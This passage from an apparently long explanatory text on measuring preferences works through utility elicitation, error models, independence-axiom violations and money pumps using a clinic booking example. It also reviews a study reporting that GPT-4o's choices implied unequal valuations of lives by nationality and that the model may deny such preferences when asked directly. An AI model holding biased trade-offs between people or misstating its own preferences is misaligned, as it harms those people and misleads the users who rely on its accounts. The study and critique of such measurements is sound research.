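If A's utility exceeds B's by α times as much as C's exceeds D's, a gamble on A or D is as good as one on B or C when A and B each have probability 1/(1 + α) and D and C each have probability α/(1 + α). A short wait adds 0.3 to the patient's utility at the high benefit and 0.5 at the low benefit, so α is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and the probabilities are 62.5% and 37.5%. She should be indifferent between a gamble on HS (62.5%) or LL (37.5%) and one on HL (62.5%) or LS (37.5%), because both have an expected utility of 0.625. Bowling and colleagues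 use this weighting to state a fifth axiom, for rewards that add up over time.

### Finding a utility by halving

The clinic can find the utility of HL by asking the patient to make choices. It could also ask her which chance of HS would make her indifferent, but the gasoline experiment in the previous section showed that such answers can be biased. Each choice is between HL for certain and a chance p of HS, with LL otherwise, and the clinic sets p in the middle of the range that is still possible.

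| Chance p of HS | Her choice | Remaining range for u(HL) | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | HL | 0.5 to 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.75 | Gamble | 0.5 to 0.75 | 1/4 |
| 0.625 | HL | 0.625 to 0.75 | 1/8 |
| 0.6875 | HL | 0.6875 to 0.75 | 1/16 |
| 0.71875 | Gamble | 0.6875 to 0.71875 | 1/32 |

Each answer halves the range, so ten answers would narrow it to less than a thousandth of its original width. Five questions about HL and five about LS are enough to predict the patient's choice in all 40,755 pairs from the first section, except those whose expected utilities differ by 1/16 or less.

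But if she picks the gamble by mistake at the first question, the clinic will search only between 0 and 0.5. She will then correctly choose HL at 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and 0.46875, and the clinic will conclude that the utility is between 0.469 and 0.5. Nothing in her answers will reveal the mistake. Such mistakes are common. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people are consistent in only about 75–85% of their risky choices on average.

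### Learning from answers with errors

Chen and Liu assume that a person has stable utilities but adds a random error to the expected utility of each gamble before choosing. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the probability that she chooses A over B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(EU(A) − EU(B)) / σ)),

where EU is expected utility and σ is the size of the errors. This is the Bradley-Terry model with expected utilities as the scores. When the difference is large compared with σ, she nearly always chooses the better gamble, and when it is small, she might as well toss a coin.

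Suppose the patient's σ is 0.1. She answers the first halving question correctly 88% of the time, because HL beats the gamble by 0.2. At p = 0.6875, HL beats the gamble by only 0.0125, so she is right 53% of the time. Halving works badly here because it leads to the questions she answers least reliably, and her chance of getting all five right is about 11%.

Her mistakes are also informative. Suppose the clinic asks her the same two questions many times. She chooses HL 88% of the time when p is 0.5, so u(HL) − 0.5 is about 2σ. She chooses it 38% of the time when p is 0.75, so 0.75 − u(HL) is about 0.5σ. Only u(HL) = 0.7 and σ = 0.1 fit both.

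Maximum likelihood applies the same idea when every question is different. It picks the utilities and the σ that together give the highest probability to the answers that the person actually gave. Searching for them directly is awkward because σ divides every utility. Chen and Liu therefore search for the scaled values v = u/σ, which for the patient are 10, 7, 5 and 0. They maximise

−Σₖ log(1 + exp(−zₖ Σⱼ dₖⱼ vⱼ)).

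Here zₖ is 1 if she chose the first gamble in question k and −1 if she chose the second, and dₖⱼ is the first gamble's probability of outcome j minus the second's. The problem is now a convex programme, so a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. Dividing every v by the v of the best outcome recovers the utilities.

Chen and Liu designed the method for amounts of money. They don't assume a formula for the utility curve, but they require that more money is better, that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before, and that the curve isn't too steep. These constraints are linear, so the programme stays convex. It also stays convex without them, so the method could handle the clinic's outcomes, which don't lie along a scale as money does.

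If no permitted utilities give the chosen gambles a higher total expected utility than the rejected ones, the best estimate of σ is infinite, and each answer is a coin toss under the model. If some utilities explain every answer, the likelihood can keep rising as σ shrinks towards zero, so Chen and Liu impose a minimum on σ.

They also prove a bound on the error in the estimates of v. With N distinct outcomes and K answers, the bound shrinks in proportion to √(N/K), so halving it takes four times as many answers. This requires questions that are varied enough to determine every value. The clinic would learn nothing about LS from a thousand comparisons of HL with gambles on HS and LL. The bound is useful only as a rate, because it contains a constant that depends on the minimum σ and is greater than 10⁸⁶ at the setting in Chen and Liu's experiments.

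The experiments used a simulated person with a known utility curve for sums up to $100,000. Chen and Liu generated random pairs of gambles, let the simulated person choose with errors, and averaged the results over 30 runs. The error fell steadily as the answers increased to 5,000 when they estimated σ together with the utilities, but hardly fell when they fixed σ at a wrong value. Assuming that more money is better and that each extra dollar matters less than the last also reduced the number of answers needed.

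These results support the theory, but they don't show how many answers a real person would have to give. The simulated σ was 10, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1 more than the worst. Someone with errors that large would choose $100,000 over nothing 52.5% of the time. In the test with 200 distinct amounts, the largest error in v after 1,000 well-varied comparisons was 0.154 on average. The true values all lay between 0 and 0.1, so guessing zero for every amount would have done better. Real people are far more consistent than this, so the method should need fewer answers from them, but it wasn't tested on people.

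### Choosing which gambles to compare

Badly chosen questions can mislead the clinic even if every answer is correct. Suppose it compares HL only with gambles that have a 10% to 40% chance of HS. The patient always chooses HL, so the clinic can predict further answers of this kind perfectly, but it has learned only that the utility of HL is above 0.4. It can't tell whether she would accept a booking with a 60% chance of HS. Expected utility is a weighted sum, with the probabilities as features and the utilities as weights. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* shows that, for utilities of this form, a learner that receives random comparisons may predict well without recovering the weights, even if every answer is correct. A learner that chooses its own comparisons can recover them efficiently, with or without errors in the answers.

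One way to choose questions is geometric. The clinic's two unknowns, u(HL) and u(LS), are the coordinates of a point in a square. Each question divides the square with a straight line, and the answer shows which side the point is on. Market researchers already use a "polyhedral" method that cuts the remaining region roughly in half each time. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, point out that its successive cuts can be nearly parallel, which leaves the region thin but still long. Their method finds the smallest ball that contains the region and makes perpendicular cuts through its centre, one for each unknown. It then constructs gambles that produce those cuts.

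In the clinic, G1 against G2 and HL against LS would make a suitable first round. The first choice shows whether the two utilities add up to more than 1, and the second shows which is larger. The lines that separate the possible answers cross at right angles in the middle of the square. The patient chooses G2 and HL, which narrows her possible utilities to a quarter of the square. The smallest circle around that quarter has a radius of 0.5, down from 0.71 for the whole square.

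Wei and colleagues prove that with d unknowns, each round of d questions reduces the radius to at most √(1 − 1/d) times its previous value. This factor is about 71% for two unknowns but 95% for ten, so with ten unknowns it could take 140 questions to be sure of halving the radius. Bisecting each utility's range separately, as in the table above, would halve all ten ranges with ten questions. Wei and colleagues' guarantee is a worst case for regions of any shape, and it also covers attribute weights, which a clinic might want to learn without gambles. In their simulations, the new method did about as well as the older one on attribute weights and converged steadily on utilities for money.

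Both procedures assume error-free answers, and a single mistake can permanently rule out the true values. The constructed gambles can also be hard to judge. In the patient's second round, one suitable question would compare an even chance of HL or LL with a gamble that has a 50% chance of LS, a 25% chance of HS and a 25% chance of LL. She is more likely to misjudge that than a choice between a sure outcome and a simple gamble. For answers with errors, Chen and Liu suggest a gentler rule of aiming the next question at the combination of values that earlier questions have tested least.

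### When nobody states the probabilities

So far, the patient has known the chances in every question. In real decisions she seldom does, so she has to rely on her own beliefs, and her choices then reflect both what she expects and what she wants.

Suppose her treatment may work or fail, and she will need a check-up afterwards. The clinic can promise her a quick check-up if the treatment fails and a slow one if it works, or the reverse. The value of a quick check-up may depend on what has happened, since waiting is worse for someone who is still ill. In the terms of the theory, her utility depends on the state of the world. She will choose the first promise if the chance of failure times the gain from a quick check-up after a failure is greater than the chance of success times the gain after a success. Two patients might see it like this:

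| | Believed chance of failure | Gain if it fails | Gain if it works | Chance × gain if it fails | Chance × gain if it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 0.2 | 6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Second patient | 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The first patient thinks failure unlikely but dreads waiting after it, while the second expects failure and minds the wait equally in both cases. Both choose the quick check-up after a failure. They would also agree about every other arrangement of check-ups, including those that offer only some chance of a quick one, because expected utility depends only on the products of probability and utility. In general, we can double a state's probability, halve all the utilities in it, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to one without changing any choice.

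A clinic that assumes utility is the same in both states will conclude that both patients put the chance of failure at 60%. If it assumes that everyone believes a published failure rate of 20%, it will conclude that both care six times as much about a quick check-up after a failure. The same problem arises with the emergency-room doctors in the first section, because a doctor who treats a patient at a risk of 10% may believe the risk is 50%.

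The difference matters once the patients learn something new. If a surgeon convinces both of them that the chance of failure is 20%, the first patient will keep her choice but the second will switch. The clinic can therefore separate belief from value by asking what they would choose if the chance of failure were 20%, or 40%, and halving the range as before. The first patient would be indifferent at 1/7, which shows that a quick check-up is worth six times as much to her after a failure as otherwise. The second would be indifferent at 1/2. Once the clinic knows these ratios, it can infer what each patient believes from the original choices. This works only if the patients can answer as though the stated chance were true, whatever they believe themselves.

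The clinic could also ask about beliefs directly, or offer a bet. Given a choice between $50 if the treatment fails and a ticket with a 40% chance of paying $50, the first patient should take the ticket and the second should bet on failure. But the bet measures a patient's belief only if $50 is worth the same to her whether the treatment works or not. If money were worth three times as much to the first patient after a failure, perhaps because she would have to pay for more care, she would bet on failure too, and the clinic would again conclude that she thinks failure is more likely than she does.

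## When judgements of gambles break the independence axiom

The methods in the previous section all rely on independence, which lets the clinic replace one part of a gamble with something equally good without changing the rest. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people break this rule. *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum post arguing that rational people may break it, gives the choices in euros. They are easiest to compare as payments on 100 numbered tickets, one of which will be drawn.

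| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1 million | €1 million | €1 million |
| B | Nothing | €5 million | €1 million |
| C | €1 million | €1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | €5 million | Nothing |

Most people choose A over B, but D over C. No utilities fit both choices. If u(0), u(1) and u(5) are the utilities of nothing, one million and five million, choosing A over B means that

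u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), or 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Choosing D over C means that

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), or 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

These contradict each other whatever the three numbers are, as the table shows. Tickets 12–100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so by independence they shouldn't affect either choice. On the other 11 tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. The statistician Leonard Savage first chose as most people do, but after laying the gambles out this way he decided he had made a mistake.

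Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky demonstrated a simpler violation in 1979, now called the common-ratio effect. They asked people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. They also asked them to choose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, which divides both original chances by four. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, recall that 80% of people took the sure payment, but 65% took the 20% chance of 4,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the majority's choices require u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000) and 0.2u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000). Multiplying the second inequality by four gives 0.8u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first.

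### Formulas that weight the probabilities

Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982, keeps a utility for each outcome but transforms the probabilities. With the outcomes ordered from best (x₁) to worst (xₙ), the value of a gamble is

V = Σᵢ [w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁)]·u(xᵢ).

The weighting function w rises from 0 to 1. It applies to the chance of getting an outcome at least as good as xᵢ, not to the chance of xᵢ alone. This makes the weights add up to one and ensures that shifting probability to a better outcome never lowers the value. If w(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. For a gamble on HS or LL, with utilities of 1 and 0, the value is w(p), where p is the chance of HS.

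In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman used the weighting function

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and estimated γ at 0.61 for gains. At this setting, a 1% chance counts as 5.5% and a 99% chance as 91%. The function explains the common-ratio choices even if utility is simply proportional to money. On a scale where 4,000 pounds is worth 1, the sure 3,000 is worth 0.75 and the 80% chance of 4,000 only 0.61. A 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 0.22, and a 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.26. Allais's choices fit too, provided that the extra four million adds little. With utilities of 0, 1 and 1.3, A is worth 1 and B 0.97, while C is worth 0.20 and D 0.24.

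Tversky and Kahneman's full theory, cumulative prospect theory, also measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and weights the two sides separately. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Preference Robust Generalized Shortfall Risk Measure Based on the Cumulative Prospect Theory*, write the value of a gamble as

∫₀^∞ w⁺(P(v ≥ t)) dt − ∫₋∞^0 w⁻(P(v ≤ t)) dt.

Here v is the value of the outcome that occurs, positive for gains and negative for losses. The left-hand integral adds up thin slices of possible gain, each multiplied by the weighted chance of gaining at least that much. The right-hand integral does the same for losses, using the weighted chance of losing at least that much. Rank-dependent utility is the special case in which w⁻(p) = 1 − w⁺(1 − p) and v is an ordinary utility function. The reference point adds a problem for the clinic, because two patients with the same values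 may answer differently depending on what they have been promised. LS is a loss to a patient who already holds a booking for HL, but a gain to one who expected LL.

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility as an account of rational choice, not a description of how people behave. She starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it. With the outcomes now numbered from worst (x₁) to best (xₙ), the value is

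u(x₁) + Σᵢ r(chance of xᵢ or better)·(u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)), for i from 2 to n.

The function r expresses how much an improvement counts when it is not certain. The previous section used a gamble with a 20% chance of HS, 40% of HL, 30% of LS and 10% of LL, and utilities of 1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0. The chance of getting at least LS is 0.9, at least HL 0.6, and HS 0.2. If r(p) = p, the value is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.63, the expected utility. If r(p) = p², the value is 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.3, or about 0.49, because unlikely improvements count for much less. The arithmetic is the same as in rank-dependent utility, with r in place of w. Buchak claims that a person may reasonably have such an r, just as they may reasonably prefer a short wait.

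### What the clinic would record

Suppose another patient is indifferent between HL for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of HS and a 10% chance of LL. Under expected utility, HL has a utility of 0.9. But if she weights probabilities as Tversky and Kahneman estimated, the gamble is worth w(0.9) = 0.71 to her, so the utility of HL is 0.71.

The clinic has three ways to act for her. It can ignore the weighting and maximise expected utility using a utility of 0.9. It can treat the weighting as part of what she wants and apply the weighted formula to new choices. Or it can treat the weighting as an error and maximise expected utility using the corrected utility of 0.71. The health economists Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed a correction of this third kind in 2001. The table gives the value of each pair of options under the three approaches.

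| Choice | Ignore weighting (0.9) | Respect weighting | Correct weighting (0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HL, or 90% chance of HS | 0.90 and 0.90: either | 0.71 and 0.71: either | 0.71 and 0.90: gamble |
| HL, or 80% chance of HS | 0.90 and 0.80: HL | 0.71 and 0.61: HL | 0.71 and 0.80: gamble |
| 50% chance of HL, or 45% chance of HS | 0.45 and 0.45: either | 0.30 and 0.40: HS | 0.36 and 0.45: HS |

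A system that corrects her weighting gives up HL for an 80% chance of HS, though she would have kept HL. It even favours one option in the question from which it learned her utility, where she was indifferent. Correcting her judgement means overriding her in cases like these, which is defensible only if the judgement was wrong. The bottom row halves both chances from the original question. Expected utility requires her to stay indifferent, but under the weighted formula she clearly prefers the chance of HS.

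A clinic that ignores the weighting will also get a different utility if it asks a different question. Suppose it asks what chance of HS would be as good to her as a 50% chance of HL. By the weighted formula, her answer is about 26.5%, and a clinic using expected utility would infer that HL has a utility of 0.265 / 0.5 = 0.53. So the recorded utility of HL is 0.90 or 0.53 depending on the question, even though she follows her own preferences without error.

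Halving the chances doesn't reveal every kind of weighting. If she used Buchak's formula with r(p) = p², her indifference at 90% would mean HL has a utility of 0.81. A 50% chance of HL would be worth 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.2025, the same as a 45% chance of HS. She would pass the test, but the clinic would record HL's utility as 0.9 instead of 0.81. Allais's gambles could expose her weighting, because B has two different prizes. If five million euros had twice the utility of one million, she would choose A and D.

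The clinic has to know the patient's weighting, whether it wants to correct it or respect it. The original question gives one equation, u(HL) = w(0.9), with two unknowns. The utility of HL is 0.71 if γ is 0.61, 0.78 if γ is 0.7, and 0.84 if γ is 0.8. Zhang and Xu, who study financial risk, suggest a way to avoid committing to one weighting function. They first fix a weighting function and use pairwise comparisons to narrow down the value function. They then allow a range of weighting functions around a standard one, on the grounds that most people's are similar, and plan for the worst case in the range. A clinic that treated the weighting as error and allowed any γ from 0.61 to 0.8 could safely replace HL with an 85% chance of HS, but not with a 75% chance. The 85% replacement is safe only if the range contains the patient's own weighting, which may not be typical.

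### Is the pattern only noise?

Some of the evidence for the common-ratio effect may come from careless answers. Suppose a patient maximises expected utility, values HL at 0.9 and makes errors of the kind Chen and Liu assume, with σ = 0.1. The expected utility of HL is 0.1 higher than that of an 80% chance of HS, so she chooses HL 73% of the time. Halving both chances reduces the difference to 0.05, so she chooses a 50% chance of HL over a 40% chance of HS only 62% of the time. An analyst who expected equal percentages would conclude that she violates independence.

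Christina McGranaghan and her colleagues raised this objection in 2024 and proposed asking people for valuations instead of choices. A person first states the sure amount that is as good to her as a chance p of a prize. She then states the amount for which a chance r of getting it is as good to her as a chance rp of the prize. Under expected utility, the two amounts should be equal. In their experiments, the amounts showed little sign of a general common-ratio effect, though individuals varied a good deal.

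Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that errors distort valuations too. One of their examples has a prize of $30, p = 0.8 and r = 0.4. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the amount. Without errors, she answers $19.20 to both questions. Suppose now that her errors raise or lower her judgement of the gamble by 1 unit of utility, equally often. Converting utility back into money means squaring, which enlarges upward errors more than downward ones, so her average answer to the question about a sure amount rises to $20.20. In the other question, the same error is divided by 0.4 before the conversion, and her average answer is $25.45. The difference looks like a common-ratio effect, but she maximises expected utility apart from her errors. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, for suitable utilities and errors, average valuations can take any pair of positive values without contradicting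 expected utility. Comparing how often one valuation exceeds the other avoids the squaring problem, but it can mislead when the errors in the two answers are correlated.

They recommend the strong paired choice test, which counts a violation only if the majority choice reverses, so that people choose A over B at least half the time but C over D less than half. Errors that only pull answers towards 50% can't produce such a reversal. Kahneman and Tversky's result passes this test, since 80% chose A and 65% chose D. In a survey of 143 earlier experimental designs, 79% show an effect if it's enough for a smaller share to choose C than A, and 41% if the majority must reverse. Another 7% show a reversal in the opposite direction. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data, reversals occur in 10% of cases in each direction.

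The gap between 41% and 10% may reflect the choice of questions. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated someone who follows prospect theory exactly, using 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. Only 383, or about 10%, produced a reversal, and in all of these the sure payment was within 20% of the gamble's average payment. In the other combinations, one option was good enough to be chosen in both pairs. This is partly reassuring for the clinic, since expected utility would predict most of the simulated person's choices correctly. But the halving method in the previous section is designed to move towards questions where the patient is nearly indifferent, and violations are most likely there.

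A reversed majority in a group's choices doesn't prove that anyone's preferences violate independence. Suppose two-thirds of the group prefer A to B and C to D. They always choose A but, because of errors, choose C only half the time. The other third always choose B and D. Then A gets two-thirds of the choices and C gets one-third, although everyone's underlying preferences satisfy independence. Echenique and Tserenjigmid accept this risk of a false positive because a test lenient enough to avoid it would detect almost nothing. In their simulations, the lenient test detected a clear prospect-theory chooser in 3 of 10,000 trials, while the strong test did so in 9,727. To learn one patient's values, the clinic can avoid the problem of mixed groups by asking her both questions repeatedly.

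### Mistake or value?

If a person's violation is stable, the clinic still has to decide whether to correct it. The best-known argument for correcting it is that people who violate independence can be led to pay money and get nothing in return.

The patient whose utility for HL is 0.71 can be led to pay for switches that gain her nothing, which philosophers call a money pump. Suppose a coin toss decides whether she can have an appointment this month. On tails she gets LL. On heads she gets HL, unless she has switched to a booking with an 80% chance of HS. Before the toss, keeping HL gives her a 50% chance of HL, worth 0.30 to her, and switching gives her a 40% chance of HS, worth 0.37, so she pays a small fee to switch. If the coin lands heads, she compares HL for certain, worth 0.71, with an 80% chance of HS, worth 0.61, and pays another fee to switch back. She then has what she started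 with, less two fees. If the coin lands tails, she gets LL, as she would have without switching, less one fee.

The argument works only if she treats a plan as a single gamble with its overall probabilities, and people often don't. Kahneman and Tversky told people that they had a 75% chance of leaving a game with nothing and a 25% chance of reaching a choice between 3,000 pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. People had to choose in advance, when their overall chances were 25% for the 3,000 and 20% for the 4,000, yet 78% picked the 3,000. Someone who looks only at the later stage would have kept HL before the toss and paid no fees. But her choices would then depend on whether the clinic describes a booking in one stage or two, which is hard to defend as a value.

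The argument also assumes that after the toss she considers only what can still happen. *On The Independence Axiom* traces the argument to Peter Hammond, who proved in 1988 that anyone who does this and also carries out her plans must satisfy independence. The post concludes that independence is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding money pumps, and describes two ways to violate it without being exploited. Edward McClennen's "resolute" chooser picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it, so she switches to the booking before the toss and refuses to switch back. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts her later choices and plans around them. She knows she would go back to HL if the coin landed heads, so she won't pay to switch.

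The post is right about the logic, but both strategies have a drawback. The resolute patient must take a booking that she now considers worse than HL, because of what would have happened on tails. The sophisticated patient ends up with a 50% chance of HL, though she would have preferred a 40% chance of HS. She would even pay the clinic to take away her right to switch back. An AI system acting for her could be resolute without any effort of will, so nobody could exploit it through her violations of independence. It would still have to decide whether to follow the plan she made before the toss or the preference she has after it, and the money-pump argument doesn't settle that.

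Another argument for independence is that only one of a gamble's possible outcomes ever occurs. If a coin lands heads, the result on tails doesn't exist, so it seems unable to make the result on heads any better or worse. Attributes of a single outcome, by contrast, occur together, so one can affect how much another matters.

Buchak answers that a gamble has features that none of its outcomes has, such as its guaranteed minimum and the spread of its results. Someone choosing once, for her own life, may care about these features without confusing one outcome with another, because she is deciding how far a chance of doing better should make up for a risk of doing worse. The forum post defends Allais's choices in much the same way. A guarantees a million, and choosing B gives up that guarantee. Neither C nor D offers a guarantee, so the tickets that look irrelevant change what the person has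 to lose.

Expected utility theory allows for some dislike of risk. If each extra euro adds less utility than the one before, a sure million can be better than a gamble with a higher average payment. This caution depends only on the utilities of the outcomes. Buchak holds that it can also be reasonable to be cautious because of how the chances are spread across the outcomes, which defenders of expected utility reject.

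*On The Independence Axiom* offers a less convincing example from ergodicity economics, a research programme led by Ole Peters that judges bets by the long-run growth of a person's wealth. When gains and losses are proportional to wealth, this means maximising the average logarithm of wealth, and when they are fixed amounts, it means maximising average wealth. The post treats this change of formula as a violation of independence. But within each setting the person maximises the expected value of a single function, which satisfies the axiom. The example shows that the utility of money can depend on circumstances, which expected utility theory allows.

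This suggests what the clinic could ask a particular patient, though it doesn't settle whether she has made a mistake. If she changes her answer when she sees the gambles laid out as tickets, as Savage did, her original answer was probably a mistake. If she treats a 1% chance as though it were 5.5% and is surprised to learn this, correcting her is reasonable too. If she understands the comparison and still wants the guarantee, a system that overrides her is imposing a theory of rationality on her. The same curve can describe a patient who is mistaken and one who understands and still wants the guarantee, so fitting w to her choices won't show which she is.

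### A fair coin for one appointment

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond described a violation that does not depend on misjudging probabilities. Suppose the clinic has one appointment left, and Ana and Ben need it equally. The receptionist is indifferent between giving it to Ana and giving it to Ben, but she would rather toss a fair coin than do either. The independence axiom rules out this preference. If giving the appointment to Ana is as good as giving it to Ben, then replacing Ana with Ben in the coin toss does not change the toss's value. Ben then gets the appointment whichever way the coin lands, so the original toss must be as good as choosing Ben.

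Weighting the probabilities doesn't help. If both outcomes have a utility of 1, rank-dependent utility and Buchak's formula also give every gamble between them a value of 1. The forum post mentions a more flexible theory, quadratic utility, which can represent the receptionist's preference by scoring pairs of possible outcomes:

V = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ·pⱼ·φ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Suppose φ is 1 when an outcome is paired with itself and 1.2 when Ana's appointment is paired with Ben's. Choosing either patient outright is worth 1, and a fair toss is worth 0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 1.2 = 1.1. A biased coin is worth less than a fair one, as it should be for someone who values equal chances. The drawback is that a learner must find a number for every pair of outcomes as well as for every outcome.

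Defenders of independence, notably the philosopher John Broome, reply that the example describes the outcomes wrongly. "Ben gets the appointment after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ben gets it because the receptionist picked him", and a better one because the process was fair. If the first has a utility of 1.1 and the second 1, and the same holds for Ana, the receptionist maximises expected utility by choosing the toss.

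This seems the right description of what she cares about. It also explains why she doesn't toss again when the coin lands on Ben. If she looked only at what could still happen, she would face the original choice after every toss and always want another. But Ana has already had her fair chance, and that is now part of the outcome.

But the same reply could explain away any violation. Someone who makes Allais's choices can say that winning nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than winning nothing in a gamble that probably pays nothing anyway. If outcomes are described in enough detail, no choices violate independence. Broome therefore allows two outcomes to count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Choices can then violate the axiom again, but someone must decide which differences are worth caring about before using the axiom to test the data.

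The richer descriptions also make learning harder. If the clinic learns the value of "Ben gets the appointment" from direct choices, it can't assume the same value when a coin decides. Some of the questions it would ask also no longer make sense. To find the utility of "Ben gets the appointment after a fair toss", the clinic would normally offer that outcome for certain, but if Ben is certain to get the appointment, no fair toss took place.

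### Scoring each gamble as its own item

The clinic can test expected utility without first choosing one of the rival formulas. It puts gambles on the same list as sure outcomes, asks for comparisons among all of them, and fits a separate score to every item. A gamble's score is thus free to be anything. Only afterwards does the clinic compare it with the probability-weighted sum of the scores of its outcomes. For the patient with γ = 0.61, gambles between HS and LL should give these results:

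| Chance of HS | Score as its own item | Weighted sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.01 | +0.05 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.10 | +0.09 |
| 45% | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 80% | 0.61 | 0.80 | −0.19 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.90 | −0.19 |

The pattern of the differences matters more than the average error. Random mistakes would scatter the differences around zero, but here small chances score too high and large ones too low. In the receptionist's case, the fair toss would score higher than either outcome, which no weighting of probabilities can produce.

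The test assumes little about gambles, but it does assume that the distances between scores are meaningful. Suppose a perfectly consistent maximiser has utilities of 1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0, but a badly chosen model squares the whole scale. An even chance of HS or LL then scores 0.25 instead of 0.5, while the weighted sum of its outcomes' scores is still 0.5. She appears to violate expected utility, although only the scale is wrong. Choices without errors would reveal only the order of the items, so the distances come from the choice model's assumptions about errors. Direct reversals, such as the common-ratio choices, are therefore worth checking too.

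A reward model could score gambles in a way that breaks the independence axiom if developers trained it on descriptions that included the risks. Ordinary training instead averages the scores of single responses, as expected utility theory does with outcomes, even if the people who compared the responses cared about the worst case.

### What language models chose

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied the test to language models' own choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and had 23 models choose between two at a time by answering "A" or "B". In the NeurIPS version, they asked each question 20 times, ten with the outcomes in each order. They used about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs. An algorithm chose most of these, favouring pairs that seemed evenly matched and outcomes with few comparisons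 so far.

Their choice model is Thurstonian, which means that it gives each item a bell curve of possible utilities with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability of preferring x to y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of preferences that had played no part in the fitting. When Mazeika and colleagues replaced the model with random answers, the figure was 50.3%. This shows that GPT-4o ranked the outcomes fairly consistently, but a consistent ranking is a much weaker property than expected utility.

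The preprint tests expected utility by adding gambles such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. It compares each gamble's score, derived from the model's choices, with the sum of its outcomes' scores weighted by their probabilities. Models that did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, had smaller gaps between the two (correlation −0.87). The trend was weaker (−0.68) for gambles whose probabilities the model had to supply itself. For example, under expected utility, the score of a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election should match the sum of the scores of the individual candidates' victories, weighted by their chances.

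These results support a trend towards expected utility, not the claim that any model maximises it. The chart of errors for gambles with stated probabilities has a scale from 0.3 to 1.0, while the utilities lie roughly between −3 and 3, so the remaining errors aren't negligible. Part of the trend may also come simply from models answering more consistently. A model that answers erratically gets unreliable scores for both gambles and outcomes, so the two will disagree even if it has no particular attitude to risk. An average of absolute errors can't separate this effect from a change in how the models weight probabilities, because it discards the signs of the differences.

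When forced to choose without a clear preference, the models often picked the same letter whichever order the options came in. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference, because averaging over the two orders made the fitted utilities predict better. But averaging would also help if the models just tended to choose one letter, so the improvement doesn't show that they were indifferent.

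The most disturbing findings concern trade-offs between people. Mazeika and colleagues scored different numbers of lives in each country and fitted a curve of the form a·ln(N) + b to the scores. By matching points on the curves, they estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This estimate requires only that two outcomes have equal scores, so it doesn't depend on expected utility. But small errors in the fitted curves can change it greatly. If a is 0.3 for both countries, a difference of 0.7 in b produces a tenfold exchange rate. Mazeika and colleagues also note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly. They treat the pattern of choices as its real values, but the choice data alone can't show whether those choices or the denial would guide the model's actions. In a separate test with open-ended questions, the largest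 models named their highest-scoring option a little over 60% of the time.

The published version lists further limitations. The descriptions don't specify a starting point, so a model that believes cancer has already been cured may place little value on the news that it has been, and scores from different models aren't strictly comparable. Mazeika and colleagues also acknowledge that utilities represent absolute moral rules poorly. A model that refused to accept any chance of breaking a promise would need an infinitely negative utility for breaking it. That violates continuity, not independence, and a list of finite scores would record the refusal only as a very strong dislike. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are for systems that developers have since replaced.

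## Getting strengths of preference from inconsistent answers

Without mentioning a gamble, the clinic might try to measure how strongly its patient prefers one outcome to another by repeating each question and counting her answers. If she chooses HS over LS nearly every time but HL over LS only slightly more often than not, her preference for HS over LS seems to be stronger than her preference for HL over LS. Reward models usually rely on this inference, because training turns the frequencies of answers into distances between scores.

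### From frequencies to distances

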